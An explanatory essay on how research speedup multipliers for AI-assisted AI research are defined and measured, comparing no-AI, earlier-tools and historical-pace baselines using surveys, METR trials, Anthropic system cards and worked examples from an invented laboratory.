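# Choosing the baseline for an AI research speedup multiplier

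## What a research speedup multiplier measures

A research speedup multiplier measures how many times faster research goes because researchers have artificial intelligence (AI) to help them. AI companies publish multipliers for their own work, outside evaluators estimate them, and forecasters use them to predict how soon AI will reach a given level of ability. Most of the debate is about AI research, because an AI that speeds up the development of its successor could start a feedback loop.

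Published numbers differ widely. In the autumn of 2026, staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were informally reporting a speedup of about 12. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that this figure is compatible with a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace. Both figures can be right because the first measures how much people sped up, while the second measures how much faster models improved, and the two use different baselines.

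Written out, the multiplier is a ratio:

multiplier = rate of research with AI ÷ rate of research in the comparison case

The comparison case is the *baseline*. A company can measure the numerator of the ratio, at least in principle, by counting its experiments or tracking the scores of its successive models. The denominator is a guess, because no company can run the same year both with and without AI. Comparing one year with the year before doesn't help much, since a company that adopted better AI in the meantime probably also hired people, bought chips and improved its ordinary software.

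A small randomized experiment can measure both halves of the ratio. The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant eight hours of active work to cut the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data). It randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, and 8 ÷ 4.4 gives a multiplier of 1.8. This result covers only one script and one working day. Measuring the ratio for all of an AI company's work would require the company to give up its models for a year, which no AI company is going to do.

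Even small experiments have become harder to run. METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower, a multiplier of a little over 0.8. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers declined to join the follow-up because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who would have shown the largest speedup were probably the most likely to decline, so the team judged its new estimate unreliable and likely too low.

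### The inputs to AI research

What AI speeds up depends on what goes into the research. Three inputs matter most here: staff time, research compute and training compute.

Staff time covers two different jobs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, separates the tasks of research scientists from those of research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed most useful for engineering, especially coding. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard tests of AI ability also mainly cover software engineering, and barely cover generating ideas and choosing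 among them. A large speedup in coding may therefore leave much of a scientist's work no faster.

Research compute is the computing power that a company spends on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. Training compute is the power it spends on the long runs that produce a finished model. Both draw on the same stock of chips, but they enter the process at different points, and an economic model by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, shows where. Its central variable is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which they define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method lets a company train an equally good model with half the compute, *A* has doubled. Two relations then describe the process:

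rate of improvement in *A* = *f*(*A*, *L*, *C*, *E*, *K*)

*C* = *g*(*A*, *T*, *D*)

In the first, *L* is human labor, *C* is the capability of the company's existing AI, *E* is the compute for experiments and *K* is the compute for running AI on research work (*E* and *K* together make up research compute). In the second, *T* is training compute and *D* is data. Better methods and bigger training runs produce more capable AI, which then helps find better methods.

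In the first relation, *C* represents AI's help with research. One way to define a research speedup multiplier is to compute *f* with the AI that staff now have, compute it again with a lesser AI or none, and divide the first result by the second. Nobody knows *f* well enough to do this exactly, but a multiplier still requires deciding which *C* to use in the denominator and what happens to the other inputs when *C* changes.

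### Four quantities that go by the name of speedup

People who quote a speedup often call it "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids that word as a primary label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and because different research communities use it for different questions. In AI research, "uplift" has referred to at least four quantities.

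The narrowest measure is time on a task. Toner and colleagues relay an account from Anthropic that its security engineers give the company's coding tool the error traces from an incident, and now resolve problems three times as quickly as when they spent 10 to 15 minutes scanning manually. If an engineer spends four hours of a forty-hour week on such problems, AI saves about two hours and forty minutes. The same work then takes a little over 37 hours, so even if the task speedup of 3 is measured correctly, the engineer is only 1.07 times faster overall. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a general model of how task speedups affect research as a whole, in which the gain depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and how far the remaining tasks act as bottlenecks.

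The next quantity up is a researcher's output, and the easy ways of counting it are poor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, offers a more careful measure in its essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. *Serial labor acceleration* is the factor by which everyone at a company would have to speed up, in meetings and thinking as much as in coding, for the company to be equally happy without AI. At a serial labor acceleration of 4, a company would be indifferent between keeping AI and having each employee do four hours of work every hour without it. *Parallel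 labor acceleration* is how many times larger the staff would have to be to make up for losing AI. It is usually higher for the same AI, because ten people seldom accomplish as much as one person with ten times the hours. The *current-work speedup* is how much longer last week's actual work would have taken without AI. Redwood Research stressed that "productivity uplift" could mean any of these.

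Software progress is the growth rate of *A*, or how quickly better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues offered a simple measure of it. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text by a factor of 700, or a factor of roughly 2.5 per year. Researchers produce these gains by testing ideas on chips, so if they work faster with the same chips, software progress speeds up by less than they do.

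The last quantity is overall AI progress, the improvement in models from all causes. Cotra described it as the growth of "effective compute", the product of training compute and the accumulated gains from better methods. When two quantities multiply, their proportional growth rates add, so speeding up software progress alone speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor. Redwood Research attributed about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. With those shares, doubling the rate of software progress while training compute grows as before makes overall progress about 1.67 times as fast.

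For these reasons, the same AI in the same month tends to have a larger multiplier for a researcher's output than for overall progress. We need to know which quantity a multiplier measures before we can ask what its baseline is.

### Three families of baseline

The *no-AI baseline* takes today's researchers and removes AI from their work. In the notation above, it sets *C* to nothing. Anthropic used this baseline when it asked its technical staff about their productivity "relative to zero AI assistance". Redwood Research's definition of serial labor acceleration also uses it, but allows staff to keep the AI systems of 2020, which were of little use for such work.

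Another family of baselines gives today's researchers the AI tools of an earlier year. A *fixed-date baseline* keeps the same year, so estimates made in 2026 and 2030 might both refer to the tools of 2024. A *rolling baseline* always uses the previous year's tools. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 belongs to the earlier-tools family because it compared a newer model with an older one and had no group working without AI. Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code does not quite belong, because it compares engineers in 2026 with what engineers actually did in 2024, under that year's staffing, projects and habits, whereas an earlier-tools baseline changes only the tools.

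The remaining family starts from the pace of progress that would otherwise have happened. Nobody can observe that pace, so analysts commonly substitute the measured rate from an earlier period, called the *historical-pace baseline*. Dividing the current pace by the historical one gives the *observed acceleration*, whatever its cause. The *AI-attributable acceleration* is the current pace divided by what the pace would be now without AI's help, so estimating it requires a judgment about causes as well as a measurement. By Cotra's account, Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 uses both in its threshold for "dramatic acceleration": overall progress must be at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation must plausibly explain the difference.

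A historical baseline needs dates, which are easily lost when a finding is repeated. The figure of about 2 for Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave its comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 around the estimate. Cotra described the same finding as a comparison with the previous twelve months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described development as happening "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". If the pace was steady until October 2025, all three versions imply the same speedup. If it was already rising, the longer period includes slower months, so twice its average pace is less than twice the pace of autumn 2025.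 Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### One document, several multipliers

Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview is a clear example of why these choices matter. The company had to decide whether the model could double the pace of AI progress, which it roughly paraphrased as compressing two years of progress into one. In a survey, its technical staff estimated that they were about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI. But the system card estimated that the effect on overall progress was less than a factor of 2, and that doubling the pace through higher staff productivity would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one observed.

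The two figures do not conflict. Both compare Anthropic with itself without AI's help, but the 4 refers to staff output and the lower figure to overall progress. Anthropic converted one to the other by estimating how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, a conversion that Redwood Research disputes. Someone who mistook the 4 for the pace of progress would have concluded that Anthropic had reached double its threshold.

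The system card also compares Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier pace. Anthropic combined the results of many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, fitted one line to the earlier scores and another to the recent ones, and divided the recent slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the earlier period ended. Progress had therefore at least roughly doubled, though the estimate relied on few models and the error for the newest was large. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and they attributed those gains to human research done without significant help from the models of the time. A speedup over the company's historical pace therefore doesn't show how much AI contributed.

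The April verdict is now out of date, but the distinction still holds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra reported that by November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

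### An invented laboratory

Companies keep most of the relevant figures private, and an invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. In this example, a laboratory's AI tools are slightly useful in 2024, moderately useful in 2025 and very useful in 2026, and its research compute triples each year. These numbers are not estimates for any real company.

| Invented laboratory | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
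|---|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration over no AI | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Research compute (2024 = 1) | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The first row compares each year's staff using that year's AI tools with the same staff using no AI. In 2024 the laboratory would have traded all its AI for employees who worked 10% faster, but in 2026 it would make that trade only if they worked four times faster.

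## The case for comparing with researchers who have no AI

The laboratory's figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026 (1.1, 1.5 and 4) all compare its staff's speed with their speed without AI. Dividing 4 by 1.5 therefore shows that staff work about 2.7 times as fast with the 2026 tools as with the 2025 tools, and dividing 4 by 1.1 shows that they work about 3.6 times as fast as with the 2024 tools. These results are rough, because the division assumes that speedups multiply. If the laboratory had only the 2.7 figure, it could not work out the total speedup from AI, because that figure leaves out the help that staff already had from AI in 2025.

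The main argument for the no-AI baseline is that it captures this total. Suppose the laboratory's tools stopped improving after 2026. A multiplier measured against the previous year's tools would drop to 1 in 2027, although losing the tools would still be equivalent to losing three-quarters of the staff's working hours. The no-AI multiplier would stay at 4. It would also mean the same thing in both years, because its baseline does not change as tools improve.

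The baseline also remains usable if AI takes over all the research. The staff would then do none of the work, so it would make little sense to ask how much faster the tools make them, but we could still ask how fast a team of unaided people would have to work to match the laboratory's results. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research built a scale of AI capability on this idea in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024). The scale begins with systems that are as useful to an AI company as having its employees run 3 times faster, followed by systems as useful as having them run 10 times faster. Above these are systems that beat top human experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than about five times as much. Greenblatt guessed that such systems might be worth a factor of more than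 30, but called the number very unclear and thought the measure less helpful once AI had made human researchers obsolete.

The experts in this comparison may use only the AI that was publicly available in January 2023. Greenblatt set this limit because an expert with current tools might hand the whole task to an AI, and the test would then compare the AI with itself. A baseline with earlier tools eventually has the same problem, because at some point last year's tools can do the whole task too.

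### The indifference question

Greenblatt's later measure, serial labor acceleration, turns the baseline into a question a manager could answer. In the Redwood Research essay, the company decides whether to give up its AI in exchange for having its whole staff sped up by a factor of X, considering productivity and ignoring safety. At an X of 1 it would refuse, because it would lose its AI and gain nothing, while at an X of 100 it would accept. The serial labor acceleration is the value of X at which its answer changes.

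The indifference question has an advantage over timing people because it weighs work by its usefulness. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour, and building it by hand would have taken thirty. The current-work speedup, which measures how long last week's work would have taken without AI, counts 29 hours saved. But if the dashboard was only a convenience, the researcher would never have spent thirty hours on it. The company would not give up much to keep it, so the answer to the indifference question reflects what the dashboard was worth.

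This distinction changes people's answers a good deal. METR (2026) asked engineers and researchers both versions of the question in a survey published in May. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast because of AI tools, but the median reported change in the value of their work was a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR thinks value is closer to what survey designers usually want to know, but suspects that respondents often think in terms of speed.

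Greenblatt's allowance for "only 2020 AIs" lets employees keep their spam filters and much of web search, which relied on machine learning long before chatbots and which a literal ban on AI would take away. The offer therefore removes only the systems that people have in mind when they talk about AI speeding up research. Strictly speaking, this makes the no-AI baseline a fixed-date baseline, with the date set before AI could do much of a researcher's job. Moving the date to January 2023, as in the earlier essay, would let the comparison team use the first version of ChatGPT, which could matter for a multiplier of 1.1 but would hardly matter for one of 4.

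The 2024 definition also included two conditions that the later question lacks: the company spends as much on computing for AI assistance as on salaries, and its staff have had some time, perhaps six months, to fit the AI into their work. Without such conditions, two companies with the same model could give different answers because one runs it more heavily or has had it for longer. The later question applies to the company as it is, which makes it easier to answer, but the result depends on the company's use of AI as well as the AI itself.

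Both definitions count only labor, not how much faster the research goes as a result. Greenblatt preferred this because the pace of research also depends on factors such as the supply of chips, and people disagree about those for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

The best-known figure that uses this baseline is the multiplier of 4 in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, which comes from a survey. Anthropic describes the survey in three sentences, which add little to the number. It reports that the answers varied widely, that 4 is their geometric mean, and that the result matched the company's own experience of the model.

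The passage does not give the wording of the question or the number of people who answered it. The same system card reports a survey of 18 people on the model's strengths and weaknesses, but does not link the two. It is also unclear whether staff were thinking of speed or value, and whether they were considering their whole job or only the tasks they used the model for. Anthropic goes on to warn that uplift "on individual tasks" does not translate one-for-one into research progress, which suggests that staff had tasks in mind. If so, the 4 is not a serial labor acceleration, which also covers meetings and thinking.

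The average also doesn't show how much the answers vary. A geometric mean multiplies the answers together and takes a root, so 2 and 8 average to 4. A company where everyone answered 4 would therefore publish the same number as one where half the staff answered 2 and half answered 8. But if the people who answered 2 do the work that everyone else waits for, the second company might run little more than twice as fast.

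Greenblatt doubted that the 4 was a serial labor acceleration. In the Redwood Research essay, he guessed, with low confidence and low precision, that the true value was about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about it in detail would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. A factor of 1.55 adds the equivalent of 22 hours of unaided work to each employee's forty-hour week, while a factor of 4 adds 120. The gap was large enough that Greenblatt would have radically shortened his forecast timelines if he had believed the 4.

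He still thought that asking employees, managers and leaders was among the best available ways to estimate the number, especially for a model that outsiders cannot use. But he wanted Anthropic to publish the question and say how long people spent answering it. He also preferred a few respondents who understood the competing definitions to an unbiased sample of people who did not. The drawback is that people who think a lot about AI forecasting probably also have firm views on how fast AI is moving. Anthropic later published more about the survey in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

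An earlier Anthropic survey shows how much the details can matter. In February 2026 the company asked 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, and relied mainly on their answers to conclude that the model could not automate its research. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, which is a test of replacement rather than uplift. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found several faults in the survey. The most cautious answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the danger level in or out, and a heading over the crucial question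 referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then contacted the five people whose first answers implied more risk, but did not check the other answers in the same way. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no, according to METR's summary of its original review.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but mainly because of evidence from outside the survey. Not all of its criticisms of the survey apply to the figure of 4. The February survey's framing would have lowered the answers, but nobody has shown that the Mythos Preview question biased answers in either direction. One criticism that does apply is METR's doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work. METR had this doubt because it had already compared such judgments with measured times and found them badly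 wrong.

There is also a way to estimate the multiplier without asking anyone how they feel. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day, and took the comparison period to be 2021 to 2024. The simplest version of his model is

*U* = *M*^*β*

where *U* is the increase in a researcher's total output, *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps with nothing except code, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

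Kwa found that *U* depends little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and running experiments. If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers move their time away from coding, so they could have produced 8 times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The time this frees for other work brings *U* to about 2.75. If the two substitute easily, researchers spend more of their time coding, so AI need only make each hour of coding about 5 times as productive to explain the same output, and *U* is about 2.9. The estimates are this similar only because *M* happens to be close to 8, and a different increase in code would make the assumption about substitution matter more.

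The quality of the code matters more. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code less than routine code, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. It fell to about 2 when he also assumed that AI-written code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a factor he drew from noisy trial data. A speedup of 1.3 on everything other than code would raise the simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and reported that colleagues at METR disagreed with him. His comparison period includes years when staff had some AI, so it is not quite a no-AI baseline.

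### Trials with a group that works without AI

The estimates for Anthropic in 2026 therefore run from about 1.5 to 4, and the obvious way to settle the matter is an experiment. The best-known attempt is METR's trial of early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not inflate the result by leading them to write longer code or split one job into several.

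When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI wasn't allowed, they couldn't use generative AI, including code completion based on language models. They could still use search engines, some of which use AI behind the scenes. This exception is similar to Greenblatt's, which allows the AI of 2020.

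The team measured the effect as a change in time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

An *S* of −50% means that tasks took half as long with AI, which is a multiplier of 2. In general, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 + *S*). In the trial, *S* was +19%, a slowdown, so the multiplier was about 0.84.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, which implies a multiplier of about 1.3. After finishing, they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%, a multiplier of 1.25. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting cuts of nearly 40%. The trial is out of date as a measure of AI tools, since it tested models from early 2025 on codebases that the developers knew extremely well, but its evidence about self-reports is still relevant. The developers got the direction of the effect wrong even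 though they had just spent many hours working both with and without AI, whereas Anthropic's staff were comparing their current work with a way of working that most of them had presumably given up. That is a reason to distrust the multiplier of 4. The developers overestimated their own multiplier by a factor of about 1.5, but that factor can't be used to correct the 4, because nothing suggests that other people using much better tools would be wrong by the same proportion.

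The follow-up that many developers declined to join began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the raw results that METR (2026) published in February, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, which correspond to multipliers of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. These figures probably understate the speedup, because the experiment lost data in ways that would hide large gains.

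Some of the loss happened before the experiment began, because participants had to agree to do about half of their tasks without AI. Developers who expected AI to save them days of work had more reason to decline than those who expected little from it. If those who declined for that reason were right about how much AI would help them, the average speedup among participants was too low.

The choice of tasks caused a further loss. Between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose such a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. Doing all ten would take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 hours with it, a multiplier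 of about 3. If the developer submits only the first eight, the totals are 16 hours and 14.4 hours, and the multiplier is 1.1. Assigning tasks by a fair coin flip does not correct for this, because the flip applies only to the tasks the developer submits.

Developers also left unfinished some of the tasks that a coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one participant finished none of their no-AI tasks. If people mostly abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the measured average time without AI is too short, which again makes AI look less useful.

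This reasoning depends on developers knowing where AI helps them. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, since its participants overestimated AI's help on average. But the bias still runs downward if developers are roughly right about which tasks AI helps with most, even if they exaggerate the gain. A developer who predicts 2 hours with AI instead of 20 could be wrong by a factor of three and still be withholding a task with an unusually large speedup. The inference is therefore reasonable, though nobody has measured the missing tasks.

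It is less clear which way other problems bias the estimate. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some refusals may have had more to do with pay than with the value of AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they could use AI, so the two groups of tasks did not always produce comparable work. METR treated the raw estimate as a likely lower bound, and noted that the refusals seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. However, the missing developers were probably the heaviest users of AI, and AI companies employ many such people.

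METR suggested shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed task. Its later pilot with Claude Fable 5 used a fixed task, but gave the comparison group an older model rather than no AI. As AI becomes more useful, the multiplier over a no-AI baseline becomes more important, but experimenters also have to pay people more to work without AI, which makes that baseline harder to test.

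### AI inside the training process

Another objection is to the definition of the no-AI baseline. If the baseline removes all AI, it removes some of the methods AI companies now use to train models, as well as the coding assistants their researchers use. Companies train reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) partly by having models attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Other models write some of the training data and grade some of the answers.

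A reader of the 2024 essay objected to Greenblatt that the definition seemed to measure the wrong thing. The reader imagined a company whose employees think twice as fast but may not use earlier models to generate data or grade answers. The reader suspected that this company might not be able to build a reasoning model as good as one made with those models on the same budget, and that the method might not work at all without AI in the training process. If so, whatever older model a company used to train its first reasoning model was already worth more than doubling the staff's speed, yet nobody would have said that the older model doubled researchers' productivity.

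As a hypothetical example, if a training run needs grades for a million answers and a person takes five minutes to grade each one, the grading would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work for one person. A company with 100 researchers would have to speed them up a good deal just to grade the answers for a few such runs. No speedup would be enough for training methods in which a model learns from its own attempts, because people cannot take the place of the model being trained. The indifference question then has no answer, and Greenblatt's allowance for the AI of 2020 does not help, because those systems could not have done the grading either.

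Greenblatt accepted the point and narrowed the definition. He had meant to count AI's help with work that employees might do or would typically do, not other uses of AI in training. He conceded that this made the definition less precise. For the near term, he suggested the more straightforward option of counting only research engineering, whose speedup a trial could in principle measure.

The narrower definition is easy to apply in many cases. An AI that debugs an engineer's script is doing an engineer's work, so it counts. A model's million attempts at mathematics problems don't count, because they replace nothing the staff would have done. Training tasks are harder to classify. A team might write 200 practice problems by hand without AI and produce 50,000 with it. The 200 count because the team would "otherwise" have written them. It would never have written the other 49,800, but they are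 a kind of work it "typically" does. Someone could reasonably count all 50,000 or only 200, and the choice could change the multiplier greatly.

The word "typically" is also a problem because typical work changes. Kwa observes that people now write very little code by hand. If typical work means what staff do in 2026, it is largely directing AI systems and checking their output, work that would not exist without AI. The baseline would then change with working habits and lose the stability that was one of its main advantages. A company can avoid this by fixing the list of activities as well as the date of the tools, for instance by asking about the kinds of work its researchers did in 2020. Greenblatt did not propose this, but it is consistent with his allowing the AI of that year.

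With a fixed list, the reply works as a definition of how much AI helps researchers with their own jobs, but it no longer supports the claim that the baseline captures AI's whole contribution. The reader who raised the objection saw this and described the opposite failure. An AI might be mediocre at everything people usually do in a laboratory, and so have a multiplier below 2, yet be so good at mass-producing training tasks that it set off very rapid progress. The reader thought this unlikely in the short term and the revised definition probably reasonable for now. Greenblatt then suggested a threshold that an AI could cross either by doubling the labor that humans would otherwise do or by making AI progress more than 1.5 times as fast overall. The second test would count AI's help inside the training process, but it requires estimating how fast progress would otherwise have been.

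## The case for comparing with an earlier year's tools

Comparing with an earlier year's AI avoids much of the trouble that training causes for the no-AI baseline. Staff with only 2025's AI could still use a model to write practice problems and grade answers, so they could still train a reasoning model, though perhaps a worse or more expensive one. There is then an answer again to the indifference question of how much faster a company's staff would have to work with last year's AI to be as useful as they are with this year's.

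Trials should also be easier to run. The developers who turned down METR's follow-up objected to working without AI, and would presumably object less to using an older model.

Comparing with an earlier year's tools helps surveys because people remember recent tools better than they remember working without AI. In December 2026, an engineer who compares current tools with those of December 2025 has to think back one year. Comparing them with no AI means thinking back several years, and an engineer who started work in 2024 may never have done the job without it. A fresh memory removes one source of error but doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on work they had just finished.

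Many decisions also depend on the yearly change. A manager considering a new model already has the old one, so the purchase is worth the difference between them. A regulator reviewing a new model may similarly want to know what it adds to the AI already in use.

These reasons all favor a recent year, so they will always support a rolling baseline but will support a fixed-date one only for a while. In 2025 most engineers could easily remember the tools of 2024. By 2030 those tools will be almost as hard to remember as working without AI, and many staff will never have used them. AI companies will probably have retired the models too, so nobody could repeat a trial with them. The argument for still keeping the year fixed is that the figures for different years then measure the same thing.

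### A baseline that rises

The invented laboratory shows what a rolling baseline leaves out. Suppose its AI improves again in 2027, and staff work 8 times as fast as they would without AI.

| Invented laboratory, compared with | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 2024 tools | 1.4 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| 2025 tools | 1 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Previous year's tools | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

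The rolling figure falls from 2.7 to 2.0, although the laboratory's staff are twice as fast as they were in 2026. It falls because the comparison staff now have the 2026 tools, which were much better than those of 2025. To keep the figure at 2.7, the laboratory's staff would have had to work about 10.7 times as fast as they would with no AI. The absolute gain was still larger in 2027. The 2026 tools raised the staff's output from 1.5 to 4 times what they could do unaided, and the 2027 tools raised it from 4 to 8 times.

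The three upper rows all show the same growth from 2026 to 2027. To see why, let *s*(*t*) be the staff's speed with the tools of year *t*, relative to no AI. The fixed-date multiplier with base year *b* is *s*(*t*) ÷ *s*(*b*), and its growth between the two years is

[*s*(2027) ÷ *s*(*b*)] ÷ [*s*(2026) ÷ *s*(*b*)] = *s*(2027) ÷ *s*(2026)

The base year cancels when one figure in a row is divided by another. Calculated from unrounded figures, 8 ÷ 4, 7.3 ÷ 3.6 and 5.3 ÷ 2.7 all equal 2. Choosing a base year is therefore like choosing a unit of measurement. It changes every figure in a row by the same factor, so people who prefer different years can still agree on how quickly things are changing.

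That growth factor is also the rolling multiplier for 2027. A rolling multiplier gives the yearly growth of every fixed-date series, but not its level. It would be 2.0 for a laboratory whose multiplier relative to no AI rose from 1.1 to 2.2, and also for one whose multiplier rose from 4 to 8. If both lost their AI, the first would lose a little over half of its working capacity and the second seven-eighths.

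### When yearly ratios can be multiplied

If a company publishes only rolling figures, multiplying them together may not give the correct speedup over an earlier year's tools. It does for the laboratory, where 1.36 × 2.67 × 2 gives the correct figure of about 7.3 for 2027 against the tools of 2024, because every number in the table comes from the same series. In practice, each yearly ratio would come from a separate survey or trial of the work that staff were doing that year, and the work changes when the tools do.

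Suppose the laboratory's work consists of coding tasks and analyses. An analysis takes 10 hours regardless of the tools used. A coding task takes 10 hours with 2024 tools, 5 hours with 2025 tools and 1 hour with 2026 tools. As coding gets faster, each staff member does more of it in a forty-hour week.

| One week's work | Hours with 2024 tools | Hours with 2025 tools | Hours with 2026 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
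| 2024: 2 coding tasks, 2 analyses | 40 | 30 | 22 |
| 2025: 4 coding tasks, 2 analyses | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| 2026: 20 coding tasks, 2 analyses | 220 | 120 | 40 |

A survey in 2025 would find that the week's work would have taken 60 hours with the previous year's tools instead of 40, a ratio of 1.5. A survey in 2026 would find 120 hours instead of 40, a ratio of 3. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4.5. But comparing the 2026 tools directly with the 2024 tools gives 5.5 for 2026's work, 2.5 for 2025's and 1.8 for 2024's. The product matches none of these because the 1.5 comes from a week with four coding tasks and the 3 comes from a week with twenty.

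Multiplying speedups is exact if every ratio refers to the same list of work. For the week of 2025, the tools of 2025 give a speedup of 1.5 and the tools of 2026 give a further speedup of 40 ÷ 24. The product is 2.5, which is the correct total speedup. Multiplication is also exact if new tools speed up every kind of work equally, because the mix of work then makes no difference.

The base year cancels only under the same conditions. If the laboratory measures each year's multiplier on that year's work, the multiplier grows from 2025 to 2026 by a factor of about 3.7 against the tools of 2024 (5.5 ÷ 1.5), but by a factor of 3 against the tools of 2025.

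Serial labor acceleration would help with part of this problem because it weights work by its value. But multiplying yearly accelerations assumes that doubling speed is worth as much to staff who are already fast as to staff who are slow. That is doubtful if fast staff spend more of their time waiting for chips.

Another remedy is to repeat the same task every year. If a later trial compared a newer model with Claude Fable 5 on the script from METR's pilot, under the same conditions, it would be reasonable to multiply the new result by the pilot's 1.8. But a fixed task gradually becomes less typical of what researchers do. The mix of work has probably changed a great deal since 2024, so multiplying together yearly figures that start then could give a very inaccurate total, even if each figure is accurate.

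### The multiplier in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, uses a fixed-date baseline. Its "progress multiplier" is the factor by which AI speeds up software progress, rather than the factor by which it speeds up the staff's work.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* uses the multiplier to convert years of human research into calendar time. It assigns a multiplier of 25 to a superhuman AI researcher, 250 to a superintelligent AI researcher (one vastly better than the best human at AI research), and 2,000 to an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The forecast estimates that people working without AI help, and improving only software, would need 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one, with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380 years. At 25 times the human pace, that would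 take about nine months, but the multiplier rises along the way, so the forecast puts the two milestones only three or four months apart.

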